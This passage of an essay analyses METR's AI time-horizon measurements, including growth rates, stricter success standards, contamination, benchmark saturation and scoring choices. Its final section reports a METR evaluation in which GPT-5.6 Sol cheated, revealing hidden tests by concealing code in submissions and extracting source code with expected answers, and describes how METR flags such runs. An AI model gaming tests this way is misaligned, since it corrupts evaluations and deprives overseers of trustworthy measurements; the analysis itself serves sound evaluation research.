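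METR's suite gives these rates for roughly the same periods:

| Period | Cyber series | Doubling time on cyber tasks (months) | Doubling time on METR's suite (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | Lyptus | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| Since 2024 | Lyptus | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Since late 2024 | AISI | 4.7 | 3.7 |

The last METR figure is a rough calculation rather than a fit. It uses only two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) and Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, November 2025), so it is the least certain number in the table.

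In all three comparisons, cyber horizons grew more slowly than horizons on METR's suite, even though that suite includes some cyber tasks. Since 2024, the Lyptus growth rate has been about half of METR's. At the Lyptus rate, a horizon takes 33 months to grow from 3 hours to 167 hours, compared with 17 months at METR's rate. Growth in both series sped up after 2024.

The limits on computing may explain part of the difference. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. METR's horizon for Opus 4.6 was just under 12 hours. Longer tasks usually need more tokens, so a fixed budget holds back the newest models most, which can lower the measured growth rate as well as the horizons themselves.

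Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports similar conditions for AISI's figure, which refers to the 80% horizon with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The success rate probably matters little to the comparison, because Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time at 80% (204 days) as at 50% (207 days).

Over such a short period, chance and new model releases affect the estimated growth rate more. In November 2025 AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. Its estimate rose from 1.5 to 2.6 doublings a year within three months, a bigger change than the remaining gap to METR's 3.2. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend. METR's chart can't be used to check this, because in May 2026 METR had no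 horizon estimate for GPT-5.5 and no reliable one for Mythos Preview.

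## Does a stricter standard of success change the growth rate?

METR has a program judge each attempt and requires a model to succeed only half the time. An employer may instead want work that a colleague would approve and an agent that rarely fails. Either requirement shortens every model's horizon, but it changes the growth rate only if it shortens newer models' horizons by a different factor than older models'.

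### Code that maintainers would accept

Programs that score code usually check only whether it passes tests. In an early comparison, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 problems from two open-source projects. The model passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, but when METR staff read 15 of the solutions, they found none that was ready to use. Even those that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further human work, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average. METR suggested that agents might be worse at documentation and code quality than at the core of the task, but improving at about the same rate. If so, a stricter standard would lower the measured level of capability without changing its growth rate, though this comparison can't test that because it covered only one model.

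In March 2026 METR made the comparison on problems from SWE-bench Verified, using five models released between June 2024 and September 2025. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) written by AI. They reviewed only solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. METR also included 47 human solutions that the projects had originally merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each solution. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its solutions accepted scores 50%.

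On this adjusted scale, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. It also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. METR treats the evidence for a slower trend as weak because that difference is less than two standard errors, compared with about nine for the difference in level.

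The trend gap also depends on which models and projects are included. It shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the benchmark at release are included, which leaves out GPT-5. In two of the projects, acceptance rose more slowly than test passes, by more than 20 points a year. In the third, scikit-learn, acceptance rose 12 points a year faster, though with a standard error of 10.

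### A constant discount

A gap of 9.6 points a year, even if real, would not show that the doubling time is longer. Suppose test pass rates go from 20% to 40% to 80% in two years and maintainers accept half of what passes. Acceptance then goes from 10% to 20% to 40%. The pass rate gains an average of 30 points a year and the acceptance rate 15, but both double every year.

METR's figures can be used to check whether a constant discount would be enough. Without the division by 0.68, the average gap is 34.9 points and the trend gap is 15.5 points a year. The division changes only the acceptance rates, so those rates can be calculated from the differences between the two versions. Dividing by 0.68 shrinks the average gap by 10.7 points, so the average unadjusted acceptance rate is 10.7/(1/0.68 − 1), or 23%. The same calculation for the trend gives the rest of this table.

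| | Average of the five models | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| Test pass rate | 58% | 28 points |
| Adjusted acceptance rate | 33% | 18 points |
| Test pass rate times a constant 0.58 | 33% | 16 points |

If the acceptance rate had stayed a constant fraction of the test pass rate, the gap between them would have grown by about 12 percentage points a year, more than the 9.6 that METR found. Relative to their averages, the acceptance rate rose slightly faster than the test pass rate. The percentage-point trends are therefore not evidence that the proportional gap is widening.

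A constant discount also leaves the growth rate of the time horizon unchanged if the steepness of the success curve stays the same, because it shortens every model's horizon by the same factor. If maintainers accept 58% of the solutions that pass the tests, a model has a 50% chance of acceptance on tasks where its chance of passing the tests is 0.5/0.58, or 86%. With a steepness of 1, those tasks are about a sixth as long as the ones where it passes the tests half the time.

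### What five models can support

METR also calculated horizons under both standards, using the benchmark's own estimates of human time.

| Model | Release | Horizon by tests (minutes) | Horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39 | 2 |
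| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 50 | 8 |

For Sonnet 4.5, the tests overstate the horizon by a factor of six or seven compared with maintainers' standards. At a doubling time of 7 months, a forecast based on those standards would reach any given horizon about 19 months later than one based on the tests.

METR's point estimate of the doubling time is 9.8 months shorter when success is judged by tests than when it is judged by maintainers. A line fitted to the rounded horizons in the table gives a similar gap, with a doubling time of about 4 months by tests and 14 months by maintainers. But the 95% interval for METR's difference runs from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer, and METR says it is hard to take seriously.

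The interval is so wide partly because the maintainers' series may hardly be growing at all, and as a growth rate approaches zero the doubling time goes to infinity. Most problems in SWE-bench Verified also fall within a narrow range of human times, so many of the horizons come from extending a curve beyond the data. (The errors in the benchmark's time estimates inflate both growth rates by about the same factor.)

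With so few models, a single one can change the result. Leaving out GPT-5 cuts the doubling time based on maintainers' judgments from about 14 months to 8, while leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead removes the growth. GPT-5 is the only model in the set not made by Anthropic, and METR found its code quality much weaker than that of Anthropic's models, so the dip in August 2025 may reflect a difference between developers rather than a change over time.

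The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a bolder conclusion from the acceptance rates. Its author fitted several curves to four of the five models at a time, used each curve to predict the fifth, and compared the squared errors. A constant had the lowest error (0.0100), followed by a step at the end of 2024 (0.0117) and METR's upward slope (0.0129). The author infers that language models had not improved at programming for over a year.

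This test favours a constant over a line when there are so few models. Four of the five came out within about seven months of each other, so predicting the oldest one means extending a slope fitted to that short period back by another eight months. If all the models scatter equally, this one prediction accounts for about half of the line's expected error. If they scatter around a steady trend by 10 points, acceptance would have to rise by about 19 points a year before the line beat the constant on average, and the estimated rise is 18.

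The apparent plateau during 2025 is no easier to establish. At 18 points a year, the acceptance rate would have risen by 11 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5. METR used 95 problems, so chance alone gives the difference between two models a standard error of roughly 9 points. The acceptance rate can also stay flat while the work improves. It barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, but many solutions went from failing the tests to passing them and being rejected only for code quality.

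The study therefore supports a large correction to the level of measured capability. Its results are compatible with the growth rate being the same under both standards, but also with almost no progress by maintainers' standards. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and METR gave the agents one attempt each, with no chance to respond to a reviewer as a human developer would.

### From a 50% to an 80% horizon

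In May 2026, after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to METR's 50% success threshold in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He considers 50% an arbitrary and low bar and thinks that a graph built on it doesn't address reliability, which he sees as the key problem with generative AI. He grants that METR's 80% chart has "the same general shape, but much lower overall performance". If that is right, the stricter threshold lowers measured performance without changing the growth rate.

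METR's success curve gives the exact condition. The odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, and at 80% success they are 4 to 1. This gives the 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β) used earlier, or in doublings

log₂(80% horizon) = log₂ h − 2/β

The last term is an error in doublings like those in the covariance formula. Fitting a line to each side by release date gives

growth rate at 80% = growth rate at 50% − 2 × (yearly change in 1/β)

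The two trends are parallel only if 1/β neither rises nor falls with release date. If newer models have shallower curves, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 50% and 80% success rates, with 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter. A ratio of 4 corresponds to 1/β = 1, and a ratio of 6 to about 1.3. Even if the ratio had risen steadily from 4 to 6 over six years, the 80% horizon would have grown only 0.1 doublings a year more slowly than the 50% horizon. If the same rise had happened within one year, it would have reduced that year's growth by 0.6 doublings, about a fifth of the annual growth METR measured for recent models.

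The recent models do seem to have shallower curves. Zhao reports the steepness for ten frontier models on METR's 228-task suite, and the formula converts it into 80% horizons. Six of the ten are in the table. (Zhao selected the data slightly differently from METR, so the 50% horizons are not METR's.)

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | Ratio of 50% to 80% horizon | 80% horizon (minutes) |
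|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 188 | 4.6 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100 | 4.9 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 241 | 5.7 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 294 | 5.6 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1,029 | 8.0 | 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 664 | 9.8 | 68 |

A line through all ten models gives a doubling time of about 4 months at 50% success and 6 months at 80%. The difference is nearly one doubling a year, though the data cover less than ten months. A commenter on the post *METR Time Horizons* noticed the same difference on METR's charts and called it a big trend break, because the trends at the two thresholds had previously moved together.

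### Why the newest curves are shallow

The shallow curves may partly come from METR's formula. It implies that a model's chance of failing approaches zero on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail at them, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. When METR (2026) changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into passes, the 50% horizon fell by the 25% mentioned earlier, but the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The ratio between them dropped to about 4, as it was for 2024 models.

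A defender of Marcus could rightly reply that these failures are real, and that a model that sometimes fails a five-minute task is unreliable in exactly his sense. But that unreliability is a small failure rate that hardly depends on task length, and the 80% horizon is a poor way to measure it.

Noise in the human completion times also flattens the curves. METR roughly estimates that removing it would lengthen 80% horizons by about 20% and shorten frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though both figures are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, these corrections would reduce the ratio in the table from 9.8 to 5.7, the same as for GPT-5.

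METR then compared ways of predicting how a model does on families of tasks left out of the fit, and a version in which all models share one steepness did best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found that a shared steepness beat separate ones on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared steepness, the 80% trend must be parallel to the 50% trend. The true steepness may still differ between models, but METR's estimates of those differences are too noisy to improve predictions, and the same noise affects the 6-month doubling time calculated above.

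A constant steepness doesn't guarantee a constant ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons either. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI is nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Suppose it is completely flat over that range and elsewhere rises by one unit with each doubling of task length. With a steepness of 1, the 80% horizon is always two units of difficulty below the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 1 hour is one unit above the flat range, so its 80% horizon is one unit below the range, at 1 minute. When the 50% horizon reaches 4 hours, the 80% horizon has jumped to 1 hour. The same improvement in ability has increased the 50% horizon 4-fold and the 80% horizon 60-fold. The 50% horizon jumped earlier, when it crossed the flat range, so the two growth rates can differ widely for a year or two and still agree over a longer period.

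Kwa, writing for METR, says the 80% horizon began as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". He warns that it is not an independent estimate, because the curve has only two parameters. If a model improves at tasks that it passes only a fifth of the time, the curve becomes shallower, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on easy tasks. The near-identical doubling times at 50% and 80% therefore support the trend less strongly than two independent measurements would.

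### Constant failure rates and higher reliability

Many jobs require more than 80%. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to extend METR's results to such standards. He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task, however far it has already got. The chance of success is then

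p = (1/2)^(t/h)

so h acts like the half-life of a radioactive isotope. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model has only one parameter per agent, the hazard rate, and halving it doubles the horizon at every success rate. This would explain why the doubling times at 50% and 80% agree. Under the model, requiring a higher success rate delays each horizon by a fixed amount of time. The table compares this delay with those implied by METR's curve with a steepness of 1 and by a Weibull curve, which generalises Ord's by letting the hazard rate change during a task.

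| Required success rate | Constant hazard | METR's curve, β = 1 | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 times shorter (11 months) | 4 times (14 months) | 6.6 times (19 months) |
| 90% | 6.6 times (19 months) | 9 times (22 months) | 23 times (32 months) |
| 99% | 69 times (43 months) | 99 times (46 months) | 1,160 times (71 months) |

The figures show how much shorter the horizon is than at 50%, and how much later it reaches a given length if it doubles every 7 months. If it doubles every 4 months, the delays are 4/7 as long. A stricter standard doesn't change the growth rate as long as the shape of the curve stays the same from one generation of models to the next.

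Later tests of constant hazard have given mixed results. Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that k, the parameter that governs how the hazard rate changes, was significantly below 1 for every model. That would mean an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this and gave up constant hazard as his starting assumption. But he noted that the values of k cluster around 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved. This stability matters more for the growth rate than the value of k, because a constant k keeps the trends at all success rates parallel.

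Ord was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. He expected a lower k to explain the difference, but Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was similar to the estimates for other models.

Zhao questions whether such curves can show how the hazard changes within a task. If some tasks have a higher hazard than others of the same length, averaging across them makes constant hazards look like a falling one, as Ord had noted in a footnote. Using repeated runs of the same tasks, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard. For some frontier models the hazard appears to rise, but only under assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Even if Ord's original mechanism was right, the averaged curve would still determine the 80% horizon on a mixed set of tasks.

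Other researchers have tested the curve on different tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes on controlled tasks of varying length. Steady geometric decay, which is equivalent to constant hazard, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped off, and strong models were nearly perfect until that point. If later models increasingly behave this way, success curves will steepen and 80% horizons will grow faster than 50% horizons, the reverse of the recent pattern on METR's suite. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that exponential decay and METR's curve give similar model rankings and similar horizons on Project Euler's mathematical programming problems.

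At 99%, the choice of curve matters much more. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although both fit the data about equally well. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or 30 months at 7 months per doubling. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Almost none of those tasks could be faulty, since a suite with 2% of its tasks broken would give every model a 99% horizon of zero. Marcus is therefore right that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, and the claim that those horizons grow at the same rate is an extrapolation from the middle of the curve.

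Reliability can also mean succeeding every time on the same task. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which a model has an even chance of passing four times out of four is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, an even chance of four passes would require an 84% chance on each attempt, and with a steepness of 1 the horizon would be 5.3 times shorter. The actual reduction is smaller because models tend to pass a given task every time or never, so a 50% chance on METR's curve largely reflects differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

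### Typical tasks and randomly drawn tasks

An "80% horizon" can have two meanings because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the statistician Jonas Moss (2026) fitted a model that accounts for this variation. His "typical" horizon is the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty. His "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of success on a random task of that length.

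A model's chance of success on a task of average difficulty matches its chance on a random task of the same length at 50%, but not at 80%. If half the tasks of some length are easy enough to multiply the odds of success by 16, and the other half are hard enough to divide them by 16, a model with even odds on an average task passes 94% of the easy tasks and 6% of the hard ones, which averages to 50%. A model with an 80% chance on an average task passes 98% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, which averages to only 59%. It reaches 80% on a random task only when the tasks are much shorter.

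For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss puts the typical 80% horizon at 21.1 minutes and the marginal one at 0.8 minutes. He argues that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, but that the difference moves forecasts by no more than about a year, "as it's just a level-shift". His own dates for reaching a one-month 80% horizon suggest the delay can be longer. Those dates depend on which curve he assumes for the growth of ability, which METR's data don't determine.

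| Assumed growth | Typical task | Random task | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a constant doubling time) | February 2029 | October 2030 | 20 months |
| Power law | April 2028 | June 2029 | 14 months |
| Quadratic (a shrinking doubling time) | February 2028 | January 2029 | 11 months |

Going from 21.1 minutes to 0.8 is a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months under linear growth, that is a delay of about 20 months. A level shift causes a constant delay only if the growth rate is constant. Moss's summary fits only the faster curves, on which later doublings take less time.

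METR fits each curve to the results on all tasks, easy and hard, so the variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower. METR staff pointed this out after Moss said that METR's 80% horizons describe typical tasks, and he conceded that his description was wrong. METR's horizons are closer to Moss's marginal horizon, which is for a random task. For the newest model in his data, probably Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while Moss's were 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one.

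Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and also calculated marginal horizons. For recent leading models, his horizons were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were several times shorter. Barry guesses that the disagreement comes from the tasks without measured human times, which researchers had to estimate. If a researcher labels a 2-hour task as 8 hours, Moss's model treats it as an unusually easy 8-hour task, so errors in the estimates get counted as differences in difficulty. Barry handled the tasks with estimated times separately.

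The variation in difficulty shifts the trend's level without changing its growth rate only if the variation is the same at all task lengths. Most of METR's longest tasks have only estimated times, so their recorded lengths are probably noisier than those of shorter tasks. That would make the newest models' success curves too shallow and lead METR to underestimate recent growth at the 80% success threshold.

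### A standard that depends on task length

All the standards considered so far require the same success rate on short and long tasks. The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead compares models with the people METR timed, who also failed more often as tasks got longer. It defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than those people. Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months at a fixed 50% success rate over the same period.

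The faster growth follows from the geometry of the success curves. METR's curves are straight lines when the log-odds of success are plotted against the logarithm of task length, and this horizon is the task length at which the model's line crosses the human one. If the human line is b times as steep as the model's, with b below 1, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by 1/(1 − b) doublings. With b at 0.72, a doubling time of 6.8 months becomes 1.9 months. The multiplier is very sensitive to b, rising from 2.5 at b = 0.6 to 5 at b = 0.8. People who gave up on long tasks for reasons other than difficulty make the human line steeper, which makes AI progress look faster on this measure.

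## What happens when the error is larger for newer models?

An error that grows with release date makes AI progress look faster than it is. METR's series could contain several such errors, because newer models may have seen more of the tasks in training, they pass most of the longest tasks, and they sometimes cheat. How much these errors matter depends on how far a wrong time horizon for one new model can move the fitted slope.

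### The leverage of the newest model

If n models are spread evenly over T years, overstating the newest horizon by one doubling adds

6(n − 1) / (n(n + 1)T)

doublings a year to the growth rate. For 12 models, that is 0.21 over two years and 0.07 over six. The table applies larger and smaller errors to the newest of 12 invented models. Without error, the doubling time is 4 months in the two-year series and 7 months in the six-year one.

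| Newest horizon too long by a factor of | Doubling time over two years (months) | Doubling time over six years (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 1.25 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 3.0 | 5.9 |

The same error changes the fitted growth rate, in doublings a year, three times as much over two years as over six. But it moves the forecast date more on the six-year line. Suppose both lines stand at 12 hours when the newest model comes out, and the two-year line reaches 167 hours after 15 months and the six-year line after 27. Doubling the newest model's horizon brings the first date forward by 2 months and the second by 3. The error raises the end of both lines by the same 0.3 doublings, but a doubling takes longer on the six-year line.

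Leaving out each model in turn shows whether any single model dominates a fit. *Think Fast* reports that its doubling time of about a year survives this check.

### Tasks that models may have seen

Witkin's first argument that METR's errors are not all alike is contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. HCAST's developers rated each family of tasks for this risk, and Witkin looked up the families in METR's first suite. He could identify 35 of the 46. Eleven of those had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public but the solutions were not. He concludes that almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks METR used carry some risk. (His count is 60% of the identified families, which vary in size, so the share of tasks could be higher or lower.)

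He adds that contamination helps models more on some tasks than on others, but it causes drift only if it also helps newer models more than older ones. It might well, since newer models' training data include more of what people have published about the tasks.

In March 2026 METR tested this by refitting the horizons without the public tasks. It counted about 15% of the suite as public: one of the 66 single-step actions, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench tasks. Witkin's share is much higher, possibly because METR counted only tasks that it had listed publicly itself, whereas the HCAST ratings also cover tasks built on problems that were already online. If so, the refit still included some tasks that Witkin would call exposed.

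Without the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down, so the public tasks caused no visible drift for those models. The 80% horizons moved more, and many recent models did somewhat worse. The main exception at 50% was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass, its success rate averaged 25%, while Opus 4.6 averaged about 97%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks ask for optimisation, such as making a program run faster, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work in general. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

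That explanation is plausible, though it relies partly on the developer's word. If it is right, the private-only figure is no more accurate than the published one, because it leaves out something the model can really do. Either way, cutting the horizon of the newest of 12 models over two years by 40% only lengthens a 4-month doubling time to 4.2 months. The jump between the last two models is much more sensitive to such adjustments. With METR's correction for noisy task lengths as well, the private-only horizon of Opus 4.6 is 5 hours 20 minutes. That is barely above Opus 4.5's 4 hours 53 minutes on the full suite with neither adjustment.

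### Training towards the test

A developer can also lengthen its models' horizons by training them on work similar to the benchmark's tasks, even if none of those tasks leak into the training data. This is the central claim of *How to game the METR plot*, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* credits to Shashwat Goel. METR's first suite had only 14 tasks that take people between 1 and 4 hours, and the best horizons passed through that range in 2025. (The Decoder's article mistakenly says the whole test covers only 14 samples, but the suite had 170.) The HCAST paper describes each task, and most in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. According to Goel's post, OpenAI has said publicly that it targeted both skills in its Codex models. Goel doesn't accuse anyone of training for METR's chart, and thinks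 developers have other reasons to want these skills.

A commenter on the post gives a rule for estimating the size of the effect. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a model's horizon is close to the length at the percentile that matches its pass rate. For example, a model that passes 70% of the tasks has a horizon near the length that 70% of tasks fall below. Fourteen tasks over two doublings is seven per doubling, so each extra task a model passes lengthens its horizon by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. If targeted training accounted for four passes by the end of 2025, the newest horizons would be 1.5 times as long as they should be. Measured in doublings, that would be a quarter of the year's growth from about 1 hour to 5 hours.

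Whether such passes count as error depends on what the horizon is supposed to measure. A model trained on hacking contests does get better at them, so its horizon is too long only if it is meant to measure software work in general.

Goel also argued that the straight line follows almost automatically from METR's formula, because any new model that solves one more task will continue the line. Another commenter pointed out that whether it does depends on when the model solves the task, which the formula doesn't determine. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the trend was exponential because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate.

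Goel also suspected that task length predicts success only for the single-step actions. If he were right, the horizons of newer models would depend on a relationship that doesn't hold at the task lengths where those horizons fall. A reader repeated the regression without the single-step actions. Average success fell by 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 when they were included, and R² dropped from 0.83 to 0.51. A METR author correctly answered that a narrower range of lengths lowers R² even if the relationship is unchanged. The longer tasks follow about the same slope, with more scatter.

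METR's researchers largely agree with Goel about the number of tasks. One of the paper's authors disputed some of the post's claims but ranked the limited number and distribution of tasks among the main problems he saw. Kwa wrote in his January post that the suite had originally been large enough, but that its size was becoming a problem because it had too few tasks over two hours. A commenter defended the chart, arguing that its trend covers six years and appears in other datasets too. Someone else replied that the industry has changed so much that the six-year trend is a poor guide to the recent one. Both points are valid, because Goel's objection casts serious doubt on the growth rate for 2025 but little on the rate since 2019.

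METR's private-only refit can't settle this dispute, since the private tasks cover much the same topics as the public ones. A better test would compare the horizons with performance on work that nobody can train on in advance. Naam attempts this with figures from inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend implies.

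A widening gap would be drift, but this evidence for it is weak. Naam compares OpenAI's figures with an extrapolation of METR's trend rather than new METR measurements for the same months, so the benchmark trend may have slowed as well. At a doubling time of 4 months, the whole period covers only one doubling. Researchers may also give better models harder work, which would hold down the success rate at each task length even as the models improve.

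### The end of the task suite

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours and few close to that, so it has almost none that the strongest models usually fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary benchmark. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, bunched up below about 93% because around 6.5% of its questions contain errors. Such a ceiling makes progress seem to slow down. A time horizon has no maximum, so the estimate instead becomes unstable near the end of the suite. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed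 that model's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In the middle of the suite, by the rule above, one task changes the estimate by about 10%.

The instability comes from the steepness of the success curve. Suppose a model passes 80% of 4-hour tasks and METR has little data on anything longer. The curve reaches 50% at 16 hours if its steepness is 1, but at 40 hours if its steepness is 0.6. Results on short tasks then strongly influence which curve METR fits. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance on an easy task and the model fails, that failure adds ten times as much to the loss that the fit minimizes as a failure on a task with even odds, so a few careless mistakes can flatten the curve. When METR counted failures on short tasks as passes, only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially, which makes the problem a source of drift.

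The penalty term that METR removed in March 2026 worked through the same mechanism. It was proportional to β², so it favoured shallow curves. This made the 50% horizons too short for weak models and too long for strong ones, with little change in between, which inflated the growth rate. The penalty also shortened every 80% horizon, most of all for earlier models, so it inflated growth at that threshold too.

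Still, the effect on the slope was modest. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by at most 20%. In the two-year example, cutting the newest horizon by 20% lengthens a 4-month doubling time to 4.1 months, and cutting the four newest by 20% each lengthens it to 4.3 months.

METR then tried eleven other ways of turning passes and failures into a horizon. One assumes that models fail even the easiest task 0.5% of the time. Another replaces the logistic curve with one that approaches 0% and 100% far more slowly. Several use no formula and instead smooth the success rates across neighbouring task lengths. The reasonable alternatives shortened the 50% horizon by up to 35% for recent models, and by less for most older ones. Several of the alternatives predicted results on unseen task families about as well as METR's curve, so the data give little reason to prefer the one that produces the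 longest horizons.

METR's choice of curve therefore probably makes recent growth look somewhat too fast. The effect is at most about as large as the 36% correction for noise in task lengths. The two corrections overlap, so one can't simply add them. Once METR had adjusted for noise, four different curves put the horizon of Opus 4.6 between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

A reader of Goel's post had earlier refitted the whole series without assuming any curve. For each task length on a fine grid, the reader estimated a model's success rate from tasks of similar length. The reader kept every length at which 50% could not be ruled out and used the median of those lengths as the horizon. The intervals were wider than METR's because distant tasks no longer contributed, but the overall trend was similar. At the time of the refit, some months before December 2025, no model was near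 the end of the suite. Opus 4.6 was near the end when METR applied its own version of the method. After METR added noise to the task lengths, the model's smoothed success rate sometimes never fell to 50%, so there was no horizon to plot.

Opus 4.5 may already have benefited from the problem on the first suite. One commenter compared its success rate in each band of task lengths with the trend for earlier Claude models and judged by eye that the model was one or two months ahead of schedule. Its horizon was four and a half months ahead. The commenter attributed much of the difference to curve fitting.

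Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they bring back the problem of measuring human completion times. Lee calculates that a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and METR would have to find someone willing to spend a month on it. The much longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update have estimated completion times, according to Newsroom America. Nguyen and Fithian add that beyond 30 hours there may be more ranges where difficulty for AI barely rises with task length, or rises steeply. Horizons would shoot up in the flat ranges and stall in the steep ones, even if ability improved at a constant pace.

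### Rule-breaking during tests

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model revealed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives about 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

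None of these figures belongs in a trend fit, but their spread shows how much a scoring rule can matter. They differ by factors of about 6 and 24, the two largest errors in the table at the start of this section. If the newest model had results like these, the choice of rule alone could shorten a 4-month doubling time over two years to 3 months.

METR usually counts every cheating attempt as a failure, which tends to make a model's horizon too short because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success makes the horizon too long. If newer models cheat more often, METR's rule would understate growth and the opposite rule would overstate it. Cheating that METR fails to detect inflates the horizon under either rule. To catch it, METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them.

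METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but a forecaster can't then use the model as evidence that the trend has continued, because METR assumed the trend in judging it.

### Errors that hide progress in newer models

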